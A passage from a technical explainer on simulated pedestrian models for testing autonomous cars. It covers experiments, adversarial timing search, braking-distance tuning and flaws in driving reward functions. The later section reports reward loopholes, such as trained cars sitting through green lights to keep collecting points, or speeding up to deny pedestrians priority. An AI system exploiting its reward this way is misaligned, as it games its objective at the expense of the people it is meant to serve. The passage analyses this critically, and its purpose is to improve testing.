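The Aalto team also tested the pedestrian on a CARLA map it had not been trained on, first without changes and then after more training on that map.

| | Crossed | Did not cross | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original map | 82.3% | 10.2% | 7.5% |
| New map, no further training | 82.1% | 8.4% | 9.5% |
| New map, after further training | 86.3% | 5.5% | 8.2% |

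The policy had evidently learned more than the layout of one town, but it was less safe on the new map. Further training recovered only part of that loss and did more to reduce the number of pedestrians left standing at the kerb. The new map used the same simulator and similar traffic, so the test is weak evidence of how the policy would perform on a real street.

Wang and colleagues then trained the pedestrian further in slower, sparser traffic where drivers yielded much more readily. Collisions were already rare there before this training. Afterward, the pedestrian hesitated, turned back and ran less often, and more often simply walked across. The researchers describe this as adapting to different traffic norms. That may be true, but slower, sparser traffic would make anybody's crossing smoother, and they didn't test the effect of yielding separately. They also didn't compare the pedestrian's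 behavior with that of people from places where drivers yield more.

A simulated pedestrian trained among drivers who never yield to it can respond to a car that slows down, because a slower car leaves more time to cross. But it cannot have learned that a car slowing near a crossing is probably yielding and will stop. In tests of automated cars, it may therefore start crossing later than a real person would, and make early, gentle braking look less useful than it is.

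The obvious remedy is to train the simulated pedestrian further in traffic that yields, but the choice of traffic matters. A pedestrian trained only with the car under test will learn that car's habits, and will learn to walk out in front of it if it always stops. That could be a fair model of someone who has lived among robotaxis for a year but a poor model of a visitor meeting one for the first time, so a tester probably needs both kinds of pedestrian.

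### When the driver learns too

In October 2025, Wang and colleagues at Leeds trained both sides of the encounter together, a simulated driver and a simulated pedestrian. Because each learns while the other is changing, the pedestrian can learn what makes drivers stop, and the driver can learn what makes pedestrians wait.

The simulation copies one real zebra crossing in Leeds. From recordings of 311 pedestrians walking in one direction and 49,167 vehicles, the researchers kept only encounters that involved one pedestrian and one vehicle. That left 77, of which 34 lasted the required six seconds. This selection makes the encounters easy to interpret but leaves out nearly everything that makes a busy crossing difficult.

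The pedestrian earns 40 points for reaching the far pavement, minus half a point for each unit of time, and loses 40 if the car hits it. Smaller terms reward forward progress and penalise stepping into the road outside the crossing. If time is measured in seconds, being hit instead of getting across lowers the reward as much as 160 s of delay. The equivalent delay in the Aalto model, before discounting, is five times as long. Neither team estimated this trade-off from data on people. The Leeds researchers chose 40 because the pedestrian without human limits crossed reasonably with that value. The driver's reward is similar, with a penalty for failing to yield.

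They trained four versions of the pedestrian: one without limits, one with limited sight, one with limited movement, and one with both limits. In the versions with limited sight, the pedestrian also chooses where to look. Its vision is sharpest straight ahead and gets much worse to the sides. By the paper's formula, its error in judging the car's position is about eight times as large when it looks 10° away from the car as when it looks straight at it.

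In the versions with limited movement, the driver's acceleration changes gradually, and the pedestrian can change speed only from one step to the next. Each step costs effort. For a change from speed $v^-$ to $v^+$ with an angle of $2\theta$ between the legs, the effort per unit of body mass is

$$U=\frac{(v^-\cos 2\theta-v^+)^2}{2\sin^2 2\theta}.$$

Walking at a steady pace takes some effort, because each landing foot slows the body a little. Speeding up takes much more. With an invented leg angle of 0.8 radians, going from 1.2 to 1.8 m/s in one step takes seven times as much effort as continuing at 1.2 m/s.

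Because the recordings show each person only once, the researchers could not fit settings to individuals. They instead estimated how the limits vary across the population, using an average and a spread for each of four settings, and drew each simulated person's settings from those distributions.

### Limits against imitation

For comparison, they also trained a pair of networks by behavioural cloning, which teaches them to copy what the recorded people did next in each situation. The table compares all five models with the recordings. The first column measures how unlikely the simulated behaviour would be among the real data, on a logarithmic scale, and the other two measure how far the simulated paths are from the real ones. Lower is better in all three columns.

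| Model | Unlikeliness | Average distance from real path | Distance at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 3.92 | 5.92 m | 11.54 m |
| No limits | 3.57 | 5.17 m | 11.79 m |
| Limited sight | 3.28 | 4.60 m | 11.36 m |
| Limited movement | 3.19 | 5.61 m | 9.41 m |
| Both limits | 2.42 | 2.87 m | 5.41 m |

The version with both limits is clearly the best. Neither limit improved the paths much by itself, and limiting movement alone slightly increased their average distance from the real ones. Even with both limits, the simulated paths ended more than a car's length from where the real people and vehicles were.

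Without limits on movement, simulated pedestrians could dash across without penalty, so they always went first and drivers never had to yield. With those limits added, the car sometimes went first, but the drivers were pushy, and when they did yield they braked too early and too hard. Adding imperfect sight made the braking more gradual, probably because a driver who is unsure what the pedestrian will do has less reason to brake sharply.

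Pedestrians in the full model also learned to look towards the approaching car when it mattered, and mostly looked ahead when it didn't, although the model neither rewarded looking around nor counted it as effort. Pedestrians whose only limit was their sight did not learn this, since they could outrun the car anyway. This is a better example of emergence than most of the ten behaviours in the Aalto model, although the researchers had only real pedestrians' paths to compare with, so they could not check whether the glances were realistic.

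The full model has one serious failure in how it represents yielding. In encounters where the real car went first, the simulated pedestrian usually went first instead. When the simulated car did go first, it drove aggressively, as it did in the version with only limited movement. A developer who tuned a car against this pedestrian could wrongly conclude that people rarely let cars go first.

Behavioural cloning failed in a different way. It did well when the car went first, but in one encounter its car slowed to a stop after passing the crossing, and in another it stopped for a pedestrian who was safely across. A cloned policy learns only from situations that real people got into, so its first small mistake puts it in a slightly unfamiliar situation, where it makes a larger mistake, and so on. With only 34 encounters to copy, such failures were almost inevitable. The result shows that human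 limits can substitute for data when data are scarce, but not how imitation models trained on thousands of hours of traffic would perform. Wang and colleagues suggest trying the cloned model again with a larger dataset.

They had fitted and tested every model on the same 34 encounters, so they repeated the comparison three times, each time holding back a third of the data for testing. The ranking did not change. But they divided the data into two-second pieces, three from each encounter, so pieces of the same encounter could end up in both the fitting and the test data. Every piece came from the same crossing. A test at a different crossing would be much stronger evidence, and might well give a different ranking.

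The real crossing is also raised, like a speed bump, and drivers may have slowed for the bump as well as for people. When the researchers added a bump to the simulation, the simulated drivers either ignored it or stopped in front of it, and the model became no more realistic. The researchers also tried to estimate the time penalty from the data, but training then took much longer and became less stable, so they went back to setting it by hand.

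### Where social norms come in

Social norms have only a small place in either model. In the Leeds version, the driver loses points for not yielding at the zebra crossing and the pedestrian loses points for leaving it, but these penalties only encode rules of the road. The reward doesn't account for the awkwardness of holding up a driver or the obligation to hurry once one has stopped. An agent rewarded only for its own safety, time and effort may hurry for a waiting car when that raises its reward, but not out of courtesy. Wang and colleagues propose refining the reward in future versions "to better capture social and contextual norms". More realistic vision or walking won't add those norms, so a modeller who wants a considerate pedestrian will have to choose a reward for consideration or find a way to learn it from people.

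## Testing and tuning a car's braking on simulated pedestrians

A developer can use a simulated pedestrian to test how a car behaves or to choose the car's settings. Wang, Dogar and colleagues (2026) did both in *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model for autonomous vehicle control*, using COMMOTIONS at the zebra crossing from the opening example. They compared how two driving systems coped with two kinds of pedestrian, searched for the worst encounters, and used them to adjust when the car starts an emergency stop.

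### Two pedestrians and two driving systems

The tests paired two simulated pedestrians, COMMOTIONS and CARLA's built-in walker, with two driving systems. The first system was CARLA's own simple controller, which follows its lane and brakes according to fixed thresholds. The second was Autoware, a complete open-source system that detects pedestrians through simulated sensors and plans its own path. Each system drove towards each pedestrian at 30 km/h, starting from a TTA of 6, 10, 14 or 18 s. The researchers ran every combination 20 times, for a total of 320 encounters. They recorded collisions, how often the pedestrian crossed first, the PET, and how often the car braked harder than 2.5 m/s².

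Neither system hit a COMMOTIONS pedestrian. Several collisions involved CARLA's walker, mostly at TTAs of 10 to 14 s. At a TTA of 6 s, the CARLA controller braked abruptly for the walker in more than 80% of runs. It braked abruptly for the COMMOTIONS pedestrian in fewer than 20% of runs at any TTA, and Autoware almost never did. The same car can therefore look jerky or smooth depending on the pedestrian model used to test it.

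An overly careful pedestrian would also produce the smoother braking and lack of collisions that Wang and colleagues take as signs that COMMOTIONS is more realistic. Gap acceptance is better evidence, because it rose with the TTA for COMMOTIONS, as it does for people, and showed no clear trend for the walker. The collision count is also weak evidence about the cars. Each system met COMMOTIONS in only 80 runs, so the lack of collisions rules out only collision rates above about 4%.

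The pedestrian also started from a slightly different position, because CARLA can only place pedestrians at fixed points on the map. At 1.25 m/s, an extra metre of walking delays the pedestrian by 0.8 s, more than half of the 1.5 s PET threshold.

### Searching for the worst timing

An adversarial search looks for the conditions in which a car does worst. Many such searches train the pedestrian to cause trouble, but Wang and colleagues left the pedestrian's behaviour unchanged and varied the timing. For each of 100 simulated individuals drawn from COMMOTIONS, they searched for the TTA between 6 and 18 s that gave the lowest PET. They used the CARLA controller because it can run large batches of simulations automatically.

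1. Run the encounter at 15 random timings and record the PET each time.
2. Fit a smooth curve to the results, with a margin of uncertainty that widens where there are few runs.
3. Choose the next timing where the curve and its uncertainty make a new low most promising.
4. Run it, refit the curve and repeat, up to 60 runs in total. Keep the timing that gave the lowest PET.

This method, called Bayesian optimisation, took about 6,000 runs here. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that trying evenly spaced timings would also have worked. With two runs at each of 25 timings, half a second apart, that would have taken only 50 runs per person. Bayesian optimisation is more useful when a tester also varies the car's speed, the pedestrian's starting point and the view past parked cars, since ten values for each of five such quantities make 100,000 combinations.

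Eight of the 100 individuals had a PET below 1.5 s, typically when the TTA was between 6 and 10 s, but the same person at the same timing was safe in some runs. Some cautious, slow walkers had their lowest PET, about 4 s, at TTAs above 15 s, because they set off later and walked more slowly when they had that much time.

The search chose the worst timing it could find for each person, so the eight worrying encounters do not mean that 8% of encounters are unsafe. They also partly reflect bad luck. If the PET at one timing typically varied by 0.5 s from run to run, the lowest of 60 runs would be about 1.2 s below the average. A tester should rerun each worrying encounter many times and report how often it goes wrong.

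### Choosing the braking distance

Wang and colleagues then tuned one setting of the CARLA controller, the distance $d$ at which it starts an emergency stop. For a set of $N$ encounters, they looked for the distance that solves

$$\min_{4\le d\le 25}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}T_i(d)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{PET}_i\ge 1.5\ \text{s},\quad a_i\le 2.5\ \text{m/s}^2\quad\text{for every } i.$$

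Here $d$ is in metres, $T_i$ is the time the car loses in encounter $i$ compared with the same drive on an empty road, and $a_i$ is its hardest braking in that encounter. The procedure rejects any distance that breaks either limit in even one encounter. From the remaining distances, it chooses the one that makes the car lose the least time.

The researchers tuned the car separately on three sets of eight encounters: the risky ones from the search, ones with COMMOTIONS individuals at random timings, and ones with Muktadir and Whitehead's jaywalker, which may dash out, freeze in the road or retreat. They then graded the untuned car and the three tuned versions on the 100 COMMOTIONS individuals, each at the timing the search had found.

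| Braking distance | Mean PET | Lowest PET | Encounters with abrupt braking | Average time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 2.48 s | 1.05 s | 83% | 0.12 s |
| Tuned on risky human-like pedestrians | 4.96 s | 1.80 s | 17% | 0.05 s |
| Tuned on random human-like pedestrians | 5.32 s | 1.23 s | 11% | 0.04 s |
| Tuned on jaywalkers | 5.52 s | 1.62 s | 38% | 0.25 s |

Tuning on risky human-like pedestrians kept every PET above 1.5 s with far less abrupt braking than tuning on jaywalkers. Tuning on random pedestrians gave a slightly smoother ride but still allowed at least one near miss. With 100 encounters each, the difference between 11% and 17% could easily be chance, but the one between 17% and 38% is probably real.

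The random set may have missed the near misses because it was small. Eight in 100 individuals were risky, mostly within a third of the range of timings, so a random encounter had a less than 3% chance of combining a risky person with a risky timing. A random set of eight had about a 20% chance of including at least one such encounter, and a set of 100 would have had a 93% chance. The search therefore saves runs during tuning, but the results do not show that it beats a larger random sample.

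Tuning also used only one run of each encounter per distance. A distance that led to a near miss in 5% of runs with each of the eight pedestrians would still pass all eight encounters about two-thirds of the time.

### Why exaggerated pedestrians make the car too cautious

Because a distance has to pass every encounter in its set, the result depends on the most difficult pedestrian. Suppose a car at 30 km/h is 25 m away when a woman steps off the kerb, 2 m from the middle of its lane. If she keeps walking at 1.25 m/s, she reaches the middle of the lane after 1.6 s, and the car reaches the same point after 3 s. The PET is 1.4 s, so the car has to arrive only 0.1 s later to meet the limit. If she freezes in the lane, the car has to stop. To avoid braking harder than 2.5 m/s², it must start braking at least 13.9 m away, and farther to leave some space in front of her. A car tuned for people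 who freeze will also start emergency stops for people who were about to get out of its way.

The comfort limit probably made this worse. The procedure held the car to 2.5 m/s² even with jaywalkers, which favours braking from farther away. But braking hard is acceptable when somebody freezes in front of the car, and at 7 m/s² the car needs only 5 m to stop. A better procedure would apply the comfort limit only to encounters with lifelike pedestrians. With extreme ones, it would require the car to avoid every collision it physically can.

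Wang and colleagues say that tuning on jaywalkers produced a much larger braking distance, but they do not report any of the four distances. Without those figures, readers cannot check the explanation against the braking arithmetic or use the same setting in another car.

### The tuning cases are also in the test

The 100 encounters used for grading include the eight risky ones used for tuning. Tuning required the car to keep a PET of at least 1.5 s in those eight, and the untuned car had already done so in the other 92 during the search. The tuned car's lowest PET of 1.80 s was not guaranteed, since the pedestrians vary from run to run and the new braking distance could have pushed one of the 92 below 1.5 s. But it is much weaker evidence than the same result on 100 new encounters would have been. The overlap also favours this car over the other two, which were tuned on different encounters.

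The grading put the untuned car at a disadvantage for another reason: the search had picked each timing because it was the worst for that car. Changing the braking may also change the worst timing, so part of the improvement may come from moving the danger to untested timings. The researchers should have repeated the search against each tuned car.

All 100 pedestrians used for grading also came from the COMMOTIONS model, so two of the three tuned cars were graded with the same model they had been tuned on. If COMMOTIONS mispredicts how people respond to braking, a car tuned on it may have learned the same error, and this test would not reveal it. A fairer test would use new COMMOTIONS individuals and then a different model, such as the one by Wang and colleagues at Aalto University.

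Wang, Dogar and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept and acknowledge that it covers one setting, one pedestrian and one simple crossing. They tuned only the CARLA controller, so they don't know whether the method would improve Autoware or a commercial system. Because the procedure tunes a single setting, it can change where an emergency stop begins but not how the car slows down, so it can't find the gradual braking that pedestrians read most easily.

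### Passing without giving way

The tuned car hardly ever stopped for pedestrians. It lost an average of 0.05 s per encounter, or 5 s over 100 encounters. A car that brakes to a stop from 30 km/h at 2.5 m/s² and regains speed at the same rate loses 3.3 s, even if it never waits. In nearly all the encounters, the pedestrian must therefore have crossed in time or let the car go first. This is not surprising, since the CARLA controller can yield only by making an emergency stop.

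The formula even rewards a car for not yielding. Suppose a woman waits at the zebra crossing while the car drives past at a steady 30 km/h, and she reaches the middle of the lane 3 s later. The PET is 3 s, and the car has not braked or lost any time. The formula does not include her waiting time, so this encounter gets a perfect score. She may well think the car should have stopped, and in many countries the law would have required it to.

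PET can also miss a conflict in which the car frightens a pedestrian back to the kerb. Pu and colleagues point out that if she never crosses the car's path, PET is undefined, however dangerous the encounter was. They therefore also used curvilinear time to collision (CurvTTC), the predicted time until the car and pedestrian collide if both continue along their curved paths. In their simulated encounters, PET identified 21.3% fewer conflicts than CurvTTC. Part of that difference may come from the cut-offs they chose, 1.2 s for PET and 2 s for CurvTTC.

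A tester could easily record who went first, how long the simulated pedestrian waited and how often she stopped or turned back. The tester could use these measurements to identify a car that never yields, but not to tell whether people would find its driving acceptable, because a simulated pedestrian cannot judge whether a car is rude. Wang and colleagues also note that COMMOTIONS leaves out group behaviour, cultural norms and eye contact.

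### The case for difficult pedestrians

Adversarial tests are still worth running because dangerous encounters are rare in ordinary traffic. Pu and colleagues found that CurvTTC fell below 5 s in only about a quarter of the pedestrian encounters they examined in the Argoverse 2 street recordings. A tester who relies on chance encounters will spend most of the computing time on uneventful crossings.

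Real people also do some of the things that make the jaywalker look exaggerated, such as tripping, dropping things and running after children. COMMOTIONS does not try to model these actions, so a car that passes tests with lifelike pedestrians may still hit somebody who falls over in front of it.

The model that Pu and colleagues trained on filmed conflicts is a compromise, because its pedestrians face unusual danger but are meant to respond as people do. CARLA's own rules control the car and the pedestrian until the CurvTTC falls below 5 s, and then the trained model controls both. Under the trained model, pedestrians yielded more than 60% of the time when a car was within 5 m and moving faster than 2.5 m/s, whereas CARLA's default pedestrians yielded less than 20% of the time at any distance or speed.

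In the Turing test mentioned earlier, people rated how realistic each encounter looked on a five-point scale. The researchers excluded seven of the 51 participants for careless or biased ratings. Among the other 44, the average scores for generated and real encounters differed by only 0.01 points, while CARLA's default encounters scored about 1.6 points lower. But the participants saw only four scenarios, from above, and all had a background in transport or a related field.

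The model suits tests of last-second avoidance better than tests of yielding. The researchers programmed the pedestrians to keep heading across the road, which increases the number of conflicts but leaves out their decision at the kerb about whether to cross. All the cars were turning right at one of two simulated intersections. The trained model also controlled the car, so the recorded episodes show pedestrians responding to that car. To test a different car, a developer would have to run the pedestrian model live.

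### From the simulator to the street

A simulated test may pass a car that would fail on the street, or fail a car that would have been fine. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real tests. Only 12 of the 235 dealt with the realism of pedestrians or other vulnerable road users. Only one compared how people behaved in simulation and in reality, and its subjects were drivers.

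Small differences between the simulated and real cars matter most near a pass mark. Suppose a simulated car at 30 km/h starts braking 14.5 m before its stopping point. It needs to decelerate at 2.4 m/s² and passes the comfort test. If the real car responds a tenth of a second later, it travels another 0.8 m before braking, needs just over 2.5 m/s² and fails. Tuning to minimise lost time tends to push the car towards such limits, so the result is especially sensitive to simulator errors.

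Testers can look for these errors by replacing one part of the simulation at a time. Lambertenghi (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested two kinds of driving software in four settings: full simulation, a physical vehicle in a virtual environment, mixed reality and the real world. Some failures in one setting did not occur in another. The physical tests used a small-scale vehicle driving indoors around obstacles, so they provide little evidence about how pedestrians respond to a car.

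The closest evidence for that comes from *Behavioural gap assessment of human-vehicle interaction in real and virtual reality-based scenarios* (2024). The researchers had people cross in front of a real automated car and a virtual copy of the car and crosswalk in CARLA. People relied more on the car's movement than on its external display at the real crosswalk, but the display influenced them more in virtual reality. The researchers suggest that more realistic motion and engine sound would help. Without those improvements, a pedestrian model based on virtual-reality experiments may respond too little to braking, and a developer who tunes a car on it may undervalue slowing down early.

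People may also judge gaps differently on real and virtual roads. *Advancing VR Simulators for Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2024) describes an earlier comparison in which most measures barely differed between the two settings. But people on the real road generally judged gaps by how soon the car would arrive, while those on the virtual road seemed to rely more on how far away it was. If so, the tendency to accept more gaps in front of faster cars, which the Leeds experiments found in a projection room, may be weaker on a real street.

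The kind of car may also matter. In a study of Argoverse 2, Pu and colleagues found that their simulated pedestrians reacted faster to the recording car, which the researchers treated as automated, than to other cars. COMMOTIONS matched people's encounters with human drivers, which may not be enough to predict how people respond to a robotaxi.

The best check on a simulated yielding test would be to repeat some of its encounters with a real car. Volunteers could meet the car at comfortable distances, and a dummy could replace them in the near misses. A dummy can test the braking but can't show whether a person would have stepped out. Even if the real and simulated results matched in all 30 of 30 encounters, they could still disagree in up to about 10% of similar cases.

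### How to read a test report

Lambertenghi and colleagues found no public code, data or other test material for 188 of the 235 studies they examined, so readers often must judge a study by its written account alone. They can find most of the problems by asking these questions.

- What is the test for? Finding faults, comparing two versions of a car and estimating its crash rate need different evidence. Encounters chosen because they go wrong cannot show how often things go wrong on the street.
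- Which pedestrians did the testers use, and how do they compare with real people? Look for gap acceptance at each TTA, and for separate results with early and late braking.
- How many different individuals were there, and how many runs of each? If nothing goes wrong in $n$ independent runs, the true failure rate could still be about $3/n$.
- Did any tuning encounters reappear in the final test? The final test should use new individuals and, ideally, another pedestrian model.
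- Did the testers search for the worst timings again after changing the car?
- What settings did they choose, and how close did the car come to each limit? An average can hide a car that barely passes.
- How did they count pedestrians who turned back or never crossed?
- Who went first, and how long did the pedestrian wait? If the report gives only the car's delay, a car that never yields may look ideal.
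- Which encounters did they repeat with a real car or real people? The report should give false confidence and false alarms separately.
- Did anyone ask pedestrians what they thought of the driving? If not, the test may support claims about safety and comfort, but not about social acceptability.

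## Errors in hand-written rewards for driving near pedestrians

Reinforcement learning sets every part of a driving policy at once, guided only by the reward function, whereas tuning a braking distance changes one number in a hand-written controller. If the trained car brakes late or never yields, the cause may therefore be an error in the reward function.

### Every weight is an exchange rate

Most driving rewards combine terms for safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules, the four categories that Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, use to sort them. The designer multiplies each term by a weight and adds up the results:

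$$r=w_s r_s+w_p r_p+w_c r_c+w_r r_r.$$

Only the ratios between the weights matter, since multiplying all four by ten doesn't change how possible drives rank. Each ratio sets a trade-off. If the reward deducts 1 point for each second of delay and 3 for an abrupt stop, the designer has decided, perhaps without noticing, that an abrupt stop is as bad as three seconds of delay. Changing the simulation's step rate can alter these trade-offs by accident. A deduction of 0.1 points per step comes to 1 point per second at ten steps a second, and 2 points per second at twenty.

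Some published prices look odd when read this way. In *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025), the car gains 25 points for finishing its route. It loses 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, 15 for leaving the road and 10 for hitting another vehicle. At these prices, a car gains nothing by swerving onto the verge to miss a pedestrian, and it comes out 5 points ahead if it hits another vehicle instead. (Safe RL methods usually limit risk by a separate mechanism too, so the trained car may drive more carefully than its reward suggests.)

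Delay, jolts and injuries are hard to weigh against each other partly because they have no common unit. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) suggests converting everything into money. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020. Assuming an hour of a passenger's time is worth $20, one death equals about 2.1 billion seconds of delay. Even if only one collision in 100 killed the pedestrian, the average collision would be as bad as about 21 million seconds of delay, before counting nonfatal injuries.

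A reward function may penalise hitting a pedestrian so heavily that the car should accept a four-second delay to avoid a one-in-5-million risk of doing so. Even if that penalty is defensible, it can produce a car that stops for everyone near a kerb.

### Eight checks on a reward function

Knox and colleagues proposed eight checks for designers to run on a reward. A reward that fails any of the first four has a fault, while failing any of the others is a warning. The examples in the last column apply the checks to driving near pedestrians.

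| Check | Sign of trouble | Example at a crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Points for behaviour that should help, not for outcomes | The car earns points each time it brakes near a person |
| Wrong preferences | A higher score for a drive that people agree is worse | Passing a waiting woman beats stopping for her |
| Wrong risk tolerance | The score justifies more risk than people accept | Saving four seconds justifies a 4% chance of hitting her |
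| Loopholes | Trained cars have a bad habit that earns points | The car speeds up to get past before a yielding rule applies |
| Missing outcomes | No term measures something people care about | The pedestrian's waiting time costs nothing |
| Double counting | Two terms measure the same outcome | The collision penalty and the repair bill both include the dented bonnet |
| Trial and error | The designer adjusts weights until the trained car looks right | The weights suit one crossing and one training method |
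| Incomplete description | Readers lack the reward, discount, step length or stopping conditions | Nobody can work out what a second is worth |

Two of the checks need some arithmetic. To compare preferences, Knox and colleagues used a car that stays parked and one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Presumably everyone would rather leave the car parked, so the drive that ends in a crash should score lower.

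For risk tolerance, they added a trip that succeeds and asked how often the car could crash before parking became the better choice. If parking scores 0, a successful trip of length $L$ scores $S$ and a crash scores $-C$, the break-even distance per crash is

$$K=\left(\frac{C}{S}+\frac12\right)L.$$

To require 100,000 km between crashes on 1 km trips, a reward function therefore needs a crash penalty about 100,000 times the reward for arriving. By the same formula, with the end-of-trip rewards in *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving*, a car on 1 km trips would break even if it hit a pedestrian every 1.1 km.

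### What the checks found in 2021

Knox and colleagues applied the checks to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, published between 2017 and 2020. They studied ten of these in detail. Only one of the ten fully described its reward and training set-up, so they usually wrote to the authors for the missing details.

Thirteen of the 19 rewards included shaping, such as points for staying near the middle of the lane or deductions for changing lanes. Deducting points for lane changes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Among the ten, eight rewards used shaping, and none of the eight kept it separate from the outcomes the designers wanted.

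Nine of the ten rewards allowed the comparison between crashing and parking, and seven of them scored the crash higher. None of the nine required a car to drive more safely than a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. Even the strictest would have allowed a crash rate 2,000 times the teenager's. The teenager's crash rate is a rough estimate, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing game, but the gap is large enough that the conclusion would hold even if the estimate were far off.

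A low crash penalty can help early in training. An untrained policy crashes constantly, and if every crash carries a very large penalty, it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that a designer can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or raise the penalty gradually to its true value as the driving improves. Either way, the final reward would reflect an acceptable risk.

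All eight teams that described their design process also used trial and error, adjusting the reward until the trained car drove satisfactorily. This probably catches the most obvious loopholes, but it can fit the reward too closely to the crossings and training method the team used.

### What changed in later rewards

The 2021 figures are out of date, but some of the faults persist. In their 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues found that most rewards still simply added up their terms, often without weights. Many gave every collision the same penalty, whether the car nudged a bollard or hit a pedestrian at speed. One alternative they describe makes the penalty proportional to $v^2+0.5$, where $v$ is the car's speed in m/s. The penalty for hitting somebody at 30 km/h is then 8.5 times the penalty at 10 km/h. Several rewards left out comfort, and none adjusted to the driving context.

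Some work still defines the reward as a sum of terms but changes the terms. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) added a measure of risk, which reduced the collision rate in dense simulated traffic from about 62% to 38.8%, a large improvement but still far too many crashes.

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, went further and dropped most of the reward terms. They had found a loophole in Roach, a popular driving system whose reward gives the car points at every step for travelling at the right speed. The right speed at a red light is zero, so a car waiting there keeps collecting points with no risk of a crash. Some cars learned to sit through green lights and wait for the next red.

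A reward for stopping at pedestrian crossings could create the same incentive. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) rewards correct stops and deducts the same amount for unnecessary ones. The deduction helps only if the program can distinguish necessary stops from unnecessary ones, which it may not be able to do when somebody is loitering at the kerb.

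The replacement that Jaeger and colleagues designed pays mainly for the percentage of the route the car completes at each step, $RC_t$:

$$r_t=RC_t\prod p_t-T.$$

The factors $p_t$ lie between 0 and 1 and shrink the reward when the car speeds, drives uncomfortably or comes close to a collision. A collision ends the drive and subtracts a further $T=1$ from the reward. With 300 million training samples, the car scored 64 on a CARLA benchmark, against 22 for Roach. On the benchmark's measure of pedestrian collisions, it scored 0.01, against 0.45 for Roach. Much of the gain came from training on 30 times as much data, which the simpler reward made practical.

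This reward still fails the comparison with a parked car. A car that crashes halfway keeps 50 points and loses 1, ending with 49, while a parked car gets 0. Jaeger and colleagues kept the penalty small so that, early in training, the car would not lose points for starting to drive. But a crash also forfeits the points for the rest of the route, which was evidently enough to teach the car to avoid most collisions. A reward can therefore fail this check and still train a fairly good driver, although it is not a measure of acceptable risk.

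The reward also has no term for giving way. A car that drives past a pedestrian waiting at a zebra crossing gets the full reward, as long as it does not come close to hitting them. In nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded traffic, the car still had trouble with pedestrians. Jaeger and colleagues suspect this is because pedestrians are small and move flexibly.

### What yielding is worth to a simulated driver

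In October 2025, Wang and colleagues at Leeds trained a driver model alongside their simulated pedestrian. They designed it to model human drivers, not to control an automated car. Its reward is short enough to check by hand, and checking it shows what could go wrong if someone used it in an automated car.

The driver earns $40-0.5t$ points for getting past the crossing after $t$ seconds, loses 40 for a collision and loses 30 for failing to yield. Suppose that driving straight through takes 6 s and waiting for the pedestrian adds 5 s. Driving through earns 37 points and waiting earns 34.5. Without the yielding term, a driver who would hit the pedestrian with probability $p$ does better by driving through when

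$$37(1-p)-40p>34.5,\qquad p<\frac{2.5}{77}\approx 3\%.$$

The yielding term changes this completely. Driving through now earns at most 7 points, even with no risk of a collision. Waiting an extra $w$ seconds earns $37-0.5w$, so driving through pays only when

$$37-0.5w<7,\qquad w>60\ \text{s}.$$

The 30-point penalty deters the driver as much as a 39% chance of a collision would. Most of the pedestrian's protection in this reward therefore comes from the yielding rule.

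These figures leave out the training discount, which shrinks later rewards by 0.5% per step. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, the discount raises the acceptable risk without the yielding term from 3% to about 13%. With the term, it cuts the wait that would make the driver push through from 60 s to less than 30 s.

### Keeping the points while breaking the norm

The program checks for yielding only once, when the car enters a zone that begins 5 m before the crossing. The driver loses the 30 points if, at that moment, a pedestrian is within 3 m of the kerb and within 2 m of the crossing, measured along the road. Most people would instead say that a driver should slow down for somebody who is about to cross and let them go first.

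Suppose a car is 20 m from the crossing at 30 km/h, and a woman 5 m from the kerb is walking towards it at 1.25 m/s. After 1.6 s, she is within 3 m of the kerb and counts as near. At a steady speed, the car enters the zone after 1.8 s and is penalised. If it accelerates at 1.5 m/s², it enters just before she counts as near and avoids the penalty. It is then travelling at about 38 km/h, which isn't penalised either, because the reward has no term for the speed limit.

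A reward that encourages speeding up to deny a pedestrian priority may not be a fault in a model of people, since some human drivers behave this way. In an automated car, the same reward would leave a loophole that trains the car to race pedestrians to the crossing.

The check can also punish good driving. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the penalty depends on where the car and the pedestrian are, not on the car's speed. A car that brakes gently and stops 4 m short has entered the zone, so it loses the same 30 points as one that drives straight through. After that, it can creep towards an old man on the crossing without losing more points unless it hits him.

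The reward doesn't depend on how hard the car brakes either. Two cars that stop for the same pedestrian and clear the crossing at the same moment get the same reward, even if one slowed gradually and the other braked at 6 m/s². Wang and colleagues note that there is no penalty for abrupt acceleration and braking, and suggest adding one.

These are all faults in the reward formula. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes such faults from gaps in the training environment, although the two overlap. For example, a car might learn to drive at people because the simulated pedestrians always back away in time. A larger collision penalty would not help, because no collisions happen in training. The designer would have to make the pedestrians more realistic.

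### Keeping outcomes and hints apart

Knox and colleagues advise designers to define the reward for the outcomes they want, add any shaping separately, and report both scores. If the shaped score rises while the true score falls, the car is collecting shaping rewards instead of driving well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends logging real measures of the task separately from the training reward. At a crossing, these could include the pedestrian's waiting time, the distance at which the car began to brake, and who went first.

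Some kinds of shaping come with a guarantee. In the best-known method, which Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999, the designer gives each situation $s$ a value $\Phi(s)$ and pays the car only for changes in it:

$$F=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

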